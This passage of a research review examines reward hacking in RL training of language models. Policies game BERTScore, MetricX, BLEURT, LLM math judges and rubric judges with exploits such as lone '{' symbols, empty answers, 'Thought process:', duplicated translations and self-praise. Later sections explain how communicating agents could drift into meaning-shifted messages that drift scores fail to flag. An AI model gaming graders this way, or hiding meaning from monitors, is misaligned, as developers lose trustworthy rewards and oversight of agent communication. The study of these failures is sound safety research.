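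This is still weak evidence that BERTScore is safe as a reward. The score barely rose, so the model had little opportunity to learn the metric's errors. The errors most likely to matter with BERTScore are also small, such as swapping "left" for "right", and a policy could make that swap in a few sentences without visibly changing the average of any metric in the study.

A more recent experiment gave BERTScore a harder task. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a language model to reconstruct a short text from an activation, the list of numbers that another model, or a copy of the same one, computes internally while reading that text. They then improved the reconstructions with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each text, the model wrote eight reconstructions, and a reward selected a good one, $z^+$, and a bad one, $z^-$. Training then minimized

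$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+)}{\pi_0(z^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(z^-)}{\pi_0(z^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are again the policy and the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the good reconstruction relative to the bad one.

The researchers compared several rewards, including the BERTScore between a reconstruction and the original text. Two others measured what a reader could learn from the reconstruction. A language model, Qwen3-32B, answered a question using only the reconstruction, then graded the answer against the original text. "Gist" questions were about the main point, and "detail" questions were about something specific. The table gives the results on 1,560 new texts after one round of training.

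| Reward used for training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore barely moved BERTScore and slightly lowered the other two scores. These changes are probably noise. In a related setup that the researchers repeated with five random seeds, the improvement in gist had a standard deviation of 0.010, larger than the drop of 0.007 here.

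Training on gist raised the gist score by 43% while BERTScore fell by 18%, so a developer who chose between these models by BERTScore would have picked the less informative one. Part of the gain in gist may be specific to Qwen3-32B, which supplied both the reward and the final grades. The reconstructions also preserved names and numbers less well, with the overlap falling from 0.232 to 0.201.

Neither study shows a policy clearly gaming BERTScore, but the policy didn't learn much from the metric in either one. The DPO experiment also had safeguards that would have blocked some exploits. The preferred reconstruction could not be highly repetitive, and it had to match the original's names and numbers at least as well as the rejected one did. Longer training, on fresh samples and without these safeguards, would be a better test.

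### Training without a reference

The word-by-word loss and BERTScore both need a reference, which agents' messages usually lack. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, had the same problem with languages that have few human translations. They used GRPO to train models on source sentences alone, with the reference-free form of MetricX-24 as the reward. Its scores range from −25 to 0, where 0 is best and a minor error lowers the score by about one point.

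MetricX overlooked serious failures. The researchers give the example of an English sentence about making gymnastics safe, which the model had to translate into Chinese:

| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented remark about athletes' concentration | −2.05 |
| A Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 |

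Each output received only about the same penalty as two or three minor errors would. The Korean translation scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET, the other metric in the comparison. The researchers also observed training runs in which a model just repeated the source sentence, and they report that quality estimation can give such a copy a perfect score.

MetricX takes the source, the translation and any reference as a single piece of text, so a model can exploit it by writing the translation twice. The second copy can then pass for a reference that the translation matches perfectly. In a preliminary experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned to do this in every output, but larger models did not. Constant answers that imitated a judge's prompt exploited language-model judges in a similar way, so learned metrics that take all their input as one text can share this weakness.

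The main experiments on these flaws used LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that translates between about 100 languages. The next table shows the results with MetricX alone and after the researchers added two checks. spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. The last two columns cover translation from and into seven representative languages. Reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU, from the seven | spBLEU, into the seven |
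|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 13.7 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 20.9 |

Before training, the model occasionally produced output in the wrong language. Training on MetricX alone made this its normal behaviour, despite a small KL penalty. The language check stopped this by giving any such output the minimum score of −25, but spBLEU was still lower than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower spBLEU to added content. That can only be part of the reason, since the starting model's outputs were even longer and had a higher spBLEU.

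The researchers then added word alignment, which pairs words in the source with words in the translation that have similar vectors. If the source has $m$ words, the translation $n$ words, and the program finds $|WA|$ pairs, then

$$P=\frac{|WA|}{n}\qquad R=\frac{|WA|}{m}\qquad r_{wa}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

As in BERTScore, additions lower precision $P$ and omissions lower recall $R$. The full reward for an output in the right language is the MetricX score plus $20\,r_{wa}$. Suppose a four-word source has a four-word translation and every word is matched, so $r_{wa}=1$. Adding two unmatched words to the translation lowers $r_{wa}$ to 0.8 and the reward by four points, nearly as much as a major error would.

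Word alignment also created a gap, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself, so a model can gain reward by leaving some words untranslated. The language detector often missed text that mixed the two languages. Liu and colleagues therefore used a second detector that finds passages in another language and masks them before the program calculates the alignment.

The evidence that the finished reward worked is fairly good. People compared translations from the trained model and the starting model for two language pairs. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the starting model's in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties.

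As the researchers increased the weight of word alignment from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7, but MetricX and xCOMET scores fell slightly. They used spBLEU to choose the weight because training could have inflated scores on the learned metrics. At a weight of 25, all three scores got worse.

Word alignment, like BERTScore, may fail to detect a reversal. The program could pair "left" with "right" and give "take the right door" a full coverage score. A developer who adapted this reward for agents would need a separate check for contradictions.

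### A learned metric as one of several rewards

Developers often add a learned metric to other rewards, hoping it will preserve the text's meaning. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) tested BLEURT in this role by training small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT and a Japanese readability score.

With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing no Japanese. In one case, instead of translating a sentence about technology changing people's lives, it wrote a simpler English sentence. That sentence scored 0.99 for readability, close to the maximum, and 0.57 on BLEURT. A Japanese translation by another version of the model scored 0.69 on BLEURT.

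The model was gaming the readability score here, and BLEURT did not prevent it. For English to Chinese, where the researchers used a different readability score, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, but the average BLEURT score fell only from 0.69 to 0.62.

Ichihara and colleagues trace the problem to the way GRPO combines rewards. It adds them first and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

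$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first reward. In the Japanese experiment, readability varied more than BLEURT throughout training.

Their method, MO-GRPO, standardizes each of the $K$ rewards within the group before adding them:

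$$A^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

With two uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese dropped to 5.6%. GPT-4o-mini rated the new model's translations higher than the starting model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

Adding a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language worked about as well. With it, ordinary GRPO used the wrong language in only 1.2% of outputs and won 71.5% of comparisons. These win rates come from a language-model judge, and the researchers did not collect human ratings.

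The calculation also applies to agents. Suppose a listener's reward is +1 or −1 equally often and is uncorrelated with BERTScore, which has a standard deviation of 0.019 within a group, as in the earlier door example. BERTScore's correlation with the advantage is then about 0.02, so it would hardly affect the messages. Standardizing both rewards would raise the correlation to 0.71, but training would then also reward exploiting BERTScore's errors much more strongly.

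Training on BLEURT does not always end in collapse. Ichihara and colleagues also trained a Japanese model, Sarashina, with GRPO on BLEURT alone, and its average score rose from 0.66 to 0.70. The hotel review scored far higher, from 0.83 to 0.90, so Sarashina had probably not found a universal output.

Companies also use learned metrics to train translation models for release. In *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), Tencent describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on xCOMET-XXL and the scores of a language-model judge. The developers added a reward for translating specialist terms correctly, because xCOMET may miss them, and a penalty for repetition, which they had noticed late in training. Tencent reports that its models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs in the 2025 WMT translation competition. Learned metrics can therefore contribute to a strong system, at least when developers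 combine them with other rewards and watch for failures.

A model trained to lower a metric also collapsed late in training. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) wanted English test sentences that are hard to translate. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, they rewarded a model for rewriting sentences so that the estimated quality of their translations fell. After 2,000 steps, their best model wrote varied and grammatical English, and the average COMET score had fallen from 0.63 to 0.48. By step 3,500, the model had collapsed, and its output contained the word pair "high high" 1,965 times. The researchers chose the earlier checkpoint by monitoring repetition, grammar and naturalness as well as the reward.

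They trained one model instead on Sentinel, a metric that predicts difficulty from the source sentence alone. Sentinel rated the rewritten sentences as much harder, but the COMET scores of their translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. The model had apparently learned to add features that raise Sentinel's difficulty rating, such as long words in long sentences, without making the text harder to translate.

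Zogaj and colleagues also rewarded similarity to the original sentence, measured by the cosine similarity between sentence vectors. At first, this reward kept increasing as the similarity approached 1. The model responded by making minimal edits, and it collapsed earlier. The researchers then switched to a fixed bonus for any similarity of at least 0.70 and a penalty below that. This gives a model no reason to raise the similarity above 0.70, but it also doesn't penalize changes in meaning that keep the similarity above that threshold. For example, "take the right door" would probably earn the full bonus as a rewording of "take the left door".

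## Training a model on a language-model judge

Developers also use language-model judges' verdicts as rewards, often in mathematics, where the judge compares a model's answer with a known one. In one experiment, training collapsed with the natural choice of judge, the one that made the fewest mistakes on ordinary answers, but not with a less accurate one.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

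Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, began with rule-based checkers, which use fixed rules to compare a final answer with the known one. These checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, usually because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected.

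They tried two judges in this role. The base judge was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned judge was a copy they had trained to check answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with each version of the reward. In the table, precision and recall cover only answers that the rules had rejected. Precision is the share of answers the judge accepted that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. The last column gives the trained model's best average score on six mathematics tests.

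| Second opinion | Precision | Recall | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Base judge | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, but its rewards surged after about 450 training steps. GPT-4o graded 1,000 responses at each checkpoint as an independent check, and its grades showed that the responses were getting much worse. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or long gibberish, and training eventually collapsed. With the base judge, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout.

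Testing the two judges directly did not explain the difference. The fine-tuned judge accepted empty symbols more often than the base judge (29.5% versus 23.6%) but accepted gibberish less often (10.6% versus 20.8%), even though gibberish was one of the policy's two main exploits against it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the base judge's flaws. The prompts may also have contributed, because the fine-tuned judge saw the question as well as the answer. In some of Zhao and colleagues' tests, seeing the question made a judge accept far more empty answers.

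xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did much better. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the worthless answers in any of six main categories. When the researchers trained a policy on it, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They think written reasoning gives misleading answers more chances to influence the judge, and that training on plain verdicts teaches a judge to ignore superficial features. The second explanation can't be enough on its own, since other judges trained to check answers were still easy to fool.

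### Predicting which flaw a policy finds first

The exposure that Lyu and colleagues calculated can be written as a number of rewarded responses per training step. If the policy writes $N$ responses per step, a pattern makes up a share $\hat p$ of them, and the judge's false-positive rate for it is $\rho^+$, then:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\rho^+$$

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should therefore learn the more common pattern first, even though the judge accepts the rarer one at a higher rate.

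To test this, Lyu and colleagues collected 14 worthless patterns, most of them from Huang and colleagues' work. They include a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", "Thought process:" and an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the problems all had whole-number answers. On its own, this model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded one only about once in 36 steps.

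The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by worthless answers that followed the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy so that each pattern appeared at a different rate in each version. Before training these versions on a judge, they measured how often each version produced each pattern and how often each of seven judges accepted it.

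The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. Three were controls that used a policy without planted patterns. Four judges graded both hard and easy problems, and three graded only hard ones. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests, which happened in 12 runs.

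| Predictor | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate for the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produced the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

AUROC is the probability that a pattern the policy exploited has a higher score than one it did not, and guessing gives 0.5. The values cover the 24 runs with the four main judges. The figure for inaccuracy is below 0.5, so choosing the more accurate judge gave no protection. The false-positive rate separated exploited patterns from the rest nearly as well as exposure did. Auditing the judge alone therefore helps identify which flaws are dangerous, but is much less useful for predicting which one the policy will find first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither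 the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

Six further runs tested the prediction with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In each run, one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Two of the runs used the doses and acceptance rates from the earlier calculation. Their fine-tuned policies produced the more common pattern about 2.1% of the time and the other about 0.4–0.6% of the time, which gave exposures of about 3.3 and 0.9–1.4. Both policies exploited the more common pattern first, by steps 50 and 60, as exposure predicted. Exposure also correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in the other four runs.

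Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, it began after the policy had received between 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the number of steps before exploitation. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step was exploited in those runs.

These results help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges, the fine-tuned one accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the base judge. These differences are larger than in Huang and colleagues' tests, which averaged over many variants of each pattern. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base judge in one. Because the base judge can also be exploited, the fact that it wasn't in the original experiment was not good evidence that it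 was safe.

The audit also provides some evidence about newer judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected nearly everything except "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, accepted only "Thought process:", on 1.5% of the problems, and "True", on 0.4%. Newer judges can evidently be much harder to fool, but they may still have a serious flaw.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

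Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the original policy solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. They ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run on hard problems, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

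The likely reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group. An accepted response has a reward of 1 and the group's mean is $q$, so its advantage is:

$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The first denominator is the sample standard deviation of the group's rewards. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted about 64% on easy problems, where an accepted response has an advantage of 0.7.

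A rejected response has a negative advantage, which is also worse on easy problems. It is about −0.5 when the judge accepts 20% of the group and −1.2 when it accepts 64%. For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the average advantage is therefore:

$$0.61\times1.87-0.39\times0.47\approx+0.96\quad\text{(hard)}$$

$$0.61\times0.70-0.39\times1.25\approx-0.06\quad\text{(easy)}$$

In general, a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response. A pattern's frequency multiplied by its average advantage was a slightly better predictor than exposure, with an AUROC of 0.993. On easy problems, honest attempts work better than most patterns. Difficulty may not be the only cause, however, because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources.

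The same calculation applies to agents' messages. Suppose an untrained speaker says "right" instead of "left" half the time, and the judge accepts 5% of these reversals and 90% of the correct instructions. With 256 messages per step, the reversals earn an average of 6.4 rewards, which is a higher exposure than that of most patterns that policies exploited. But training would make reversals less common, because the judge accepts them far less often than the 47.5% average for all messages. The danger is greater on tasks where the speaker rarely produces an acceptable message, because even an exploit that the judge usually rejects then earns more reward on average than a genuine attempt at the task.

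### Later takeovers and patched judges

A policy can exploit one pattern first and later switch to another. In two of the six runs with two planted patterns, the policy first learned to answer "{", which the judge accepted 69% of the time. By the end of both runs, it had switched to "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time. The exposure of "Thought process:" before training had been below 1.5.

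The change happens because each response's advantage is measured against the group average. Once nearly every response is "{", the judge accepts about 69% of the group, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate still has a positive advantage. The policy can switch to that pattern only if it still produces it occasionally. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the first exploit stayed. An audit should report each flaw's false-positive rate as well as its exposure, because the flaw with the highest rate may later become the main one.

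Lyu and colleagues also tried patching the judge by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. They recorded their predictions beforehand. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and it switched to another one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate in none. In the remaining run, exposure predicted a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time when it was accepting 26% of all responses, and this advantage was too small for the pattern to spread.

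This is good evidence that both factors matter, but it is narrow. All the runs used one small policy on mathematics, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. The researchers looked for 14 known patterns and had to plant them. Without planting, the policy showed no exploitation in its three runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a policy comes to produce such a pattern.

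A developer could still make the same calculation for agents by sampling a few thousand messages from the starting policy, sorting the bad ones by type, and measuring how often the judge accepts each type. The developer would need to repeat the calculation during training as the messages change, and it would miss any type of error the developer did not recognize as an error.

### A hardened judge

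Some policies find flaws that nobody planted in the judge. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 500 problems from MATH with GRPO, using Qwen3-30B's verdicts as the reward. Each run produced 8,000 responses. They then repeated the training with a hardened judge, a copy of Qwen3-30B fine-tuned on 10,000 correct and unacceptable answers, including short strings known to fool judges. Except for the median, the figures in the table are averages over ten runs with each judge.

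| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted per run, mean | 655 | 42 |
| Wrong answers accepted per run, median | 168 | 40 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Runs with at least 200 wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs that ended in very short responses | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The mean fell by 94%, but a few very bad runs with the original judge account for much of that. The median fell by 76%, which is a better guide to an ordinary run. The results on grade-school arithmetic were similar. The median fell from 86 to 17, and in one run the original judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers.

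Across both sets of problems, 88% of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were empty. The policy had learned to earn a reward by writing nothing. With the hardened judge, the number of accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74. A smaller group of exploits, which imitated the formatting of a chat between a user and an assistant, also almost disappeared.

Training sometimes failed even with hardening. Two of the ten runs on MATH ended with responses averaging fewer than 30 words, even though the judge seldom rewarded wrong answers. A low number of false positives is therefore not enough to show that training worked, and developers should also check what the policy writes.

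A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the original judge about as much as the smaller policy did in a typical run. The judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in the larger policy's three runs, although that policy also solved more problems.

The researchers also trained the small policy on General-Verifier, a specialized judge, with worse results. In their earlier tests, the judge had accepted worthless strings on no more than 4% of the questions in any of four benchmarks, but all five training runs collapsed, with the judge wrongly accepting about half of the responses. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the judge sometimes made up an answer in its own reasoning and then approved the response. The earlier tests missed this flaw because they did not include unfinished solutions. Low false-positive rates in one audit also may not hold in another. Zhao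 and colleagues had already found that General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions.

### Rewards for superficial features of open-ended text

A mathematics judge only has to match a final answer. Agents' messages have more in common with medical advice or essays, which developers often grade with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. For each criterion $k$, the judge decides whether the text meets it ($s_k=1$) or not ($s_k=0$). In the simplest form, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

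$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a rubric judge to study how a policy finds them. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each response against the rubric. A second copy checked for a superficial feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and added 0.5 to the reward if the feature was present. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on medical questions, with four features for each task.

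The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, the researchers think the feature was too rare for the policy to find it in time, which fits the results on exposure. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad responses.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
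|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies found features sooner when they were not associated with bad responses. This resembles Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare patterns associated with wrong answers tended to disappear. Six runs are too few to separate the effect of association with bad responses from the effect of frequency, and the researchers' explanation is tentative.

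Exploitation usually spread quickly once it began. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to write. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model produced the fixed format correctly 66% of the time and each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. Larger bonuses did not make the format spread faster.

The damage was clear on tests of the task itself but not on every general benchmark. HealthBench tests models on medical conversations, using criteria written by doctors. Training on medical questions without the bonus for self-praise raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model that had learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus.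 Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favours such habits. A developer who uses one judge to check another may therefore miss a bias they share.

The researchers also tested whether an automated monitor could detect the start of exploitation from the training logs, without seeing which part of the reward was the bonus. Their best monitor, which compared early and late responses, came within 16 steps of the actual start in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors, which examined training steps in isolation, each missed three of the six cases. Language drift could also be easier to detect by comparing messages over time, since a message that looks normal by itself may be part of a clear trend.

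### Credit for criteria that a response does not meet

Rubric judges also have flaws that nobody planted, and many concern meaning. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three newer reference models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but had no role in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three reference models rejected.

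With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The reward kept rising while the reference models' scores levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

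The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe why each of 53,447 undeserved credits had occurred, and then grouped the descriptions:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the response only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the required point.

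The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same. Such errors would matter for agents. If an instruction should be "take the left door and wait", a judge might give full credit to "take the left door" or accept "use the door" as close enough. These messages look normal, unlike "{" or an empty answer.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, on questions unlike those in training. It also tracks the original reward, because a countermeasure could appear to prevent exploitation just by slowing all learning.

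Running several strong judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning sign that needs only the policy. They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's prompt, sample responses $o$ to each question $x$, and compare the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

The value is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. With the weak judge, both the value and the reference models' scores stopped improving partway through training, but the reward did not indicate a problem. The correlation between the value and the reference scores was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. The value may help a developer decide when to stop training, but it cannot detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

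Those omissions mattered. After the model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the reference models preferred its answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

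The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, and only about 9% concerned accuracy or things to avoid. A model could score higher by adding material, and the answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with different rubrics to confirm this explanation. They also trained each configuration only once and relied on language models for the final comparison.

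A rubric for agents could have the same gap. If one criterion requires the message to mention the left door, "take the left door or the right door" meets it, and even a perfectly accurate judge would have to give credit. The developer would need another criterion that penalizes any instruction to use a different door, and similar criteria for every other way an added phrase could change the meaning.

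## Adding a drift score to the reward of communicating agents

Communicating agents already earn a reward from their task, so a developer who wants to keep their language stable would add a second reward to it. A drift score is a number meant to show how far agents' messages have moved from ordinary language or from their original meaning. It could be a likelihood, a BERTScore against human-written messages or a judge's verdict. If a higher score means less drift, the simplest combined reward is

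$$\text{reward}=\text{task}+w\times\text{score}$$

where $w$ is a weight that the developer chooses.

### How training can make the score uninformative

The task reward depends only on what the listener does, so a private code can earn as much reward as ordinary language, or more. The drift score is meant to penalize such codes, but any practical score misses some departures from ordinary use. Training on the combined reward discourages only the departures that the score detects. The agents can still gain from the rest, so a high score at the end of training is weak evidence that the messages have kept their meaning.

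The table shows this with invented numbers. The last three columns give the total reward at different weights.

| Kind of message | Task | Score | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 18.60 |
| Open private code | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 4.90 |
| Fluent English with shifted meanings | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 18.48 |

If the developer only monitors the score ($w=0$), the agents settle on the private code, and its score of 0.20 clearly warns the developer. At $w=1$, they settle on the fluent text with shifted meanings. A person would misread these messages, but the developer gets no warning because their score of 0.88 is almost the same as that of plain English. The agents choose this text at every weight between about 0.03 and 14.

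To make plain English win against the shifted text, the weight must exceed the difference in task reward divided by the difference in score:

$$w>\frac{0.88-0.60}{0.90-0.88}=14$$

With a weight as large as $w=20$, a difference of 0.02 in the score counts as much as 0.40 of task reward, so a vague message with a task reward of 0.30 and a score of 0.92 would beat the useful one. If the shifted text scored above 0.90, raising the weight would only increase its lead over plain English. That could easily happen with BERTScore, which gave "take the right door" a higher score than three faithful rewordings in the earlier example.

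The example assumes that the agents can find all three kinds of message. In practice, whether they can depends partly on exposure, meaning how often the untrained agents already produce the shifted usage and how often the score fails to penalize it.

### Does task reward favour private codes?

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela turned translation into a game between two agents. The speaker translates a French picture caption into English, and the listener translates the English into German. The speaker's reward is the log-probability that the listener assigns to the correct German caption. Neither agent trains on the human-written English captions for the same pictures, so BLEU against those captions is an independent measure of drift. BLEU for the final German measures task success.

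| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward and image score | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and likelihood | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task reward, likelihood and image score | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. One speaker used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", although no training text linked the two words. In examples of this substitution, the listener still wrote "kind", the German word for child.

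These figures support the premise only in part. Training the listener alone gave most of the improvement in German without any drift. Agents with extra rewards for their English also did better at the task than agents without those rewards, so the private code was not the best solution. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in the same game. Training on the task alone raised German BLEU by 11.3 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2, while the paper's own method raised German by 12.6 and kept the English score.

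In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, a speaker that invented its own language led the agent listener to the right picture in 98% of the difficult games, compared with 77% for an ordinary captioning model. Human listeners who received the invented messages could only guess.

Task reward can also favour a particular change in a word's meaning. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) trained pairs of agents to play the strategy game MiniRTS, with an instructor sending commands in English and an executor carrying them out. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen, so a pair gains when the executor misreads "swordman" as "spearman". The researchers think this is why the meaning of "swordman" shifted more than the meanings of other unit names.

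The drift score fails only when a change of meaning helps with the task and the score barely registers it. If the shifted text in the invented example earned no more task reward than plain English, plain English would beat it at any positive weight, and would also beat the open private code at any weight above about 0.43.

### Better scores without better understanding

Lazaridou and colleagues tested several drift scores against human listeners, including their two likelihoods, one computed with the target picture and one without it. They also measured how many of the message's words, excluding common function words, appear in human captions of the picture.

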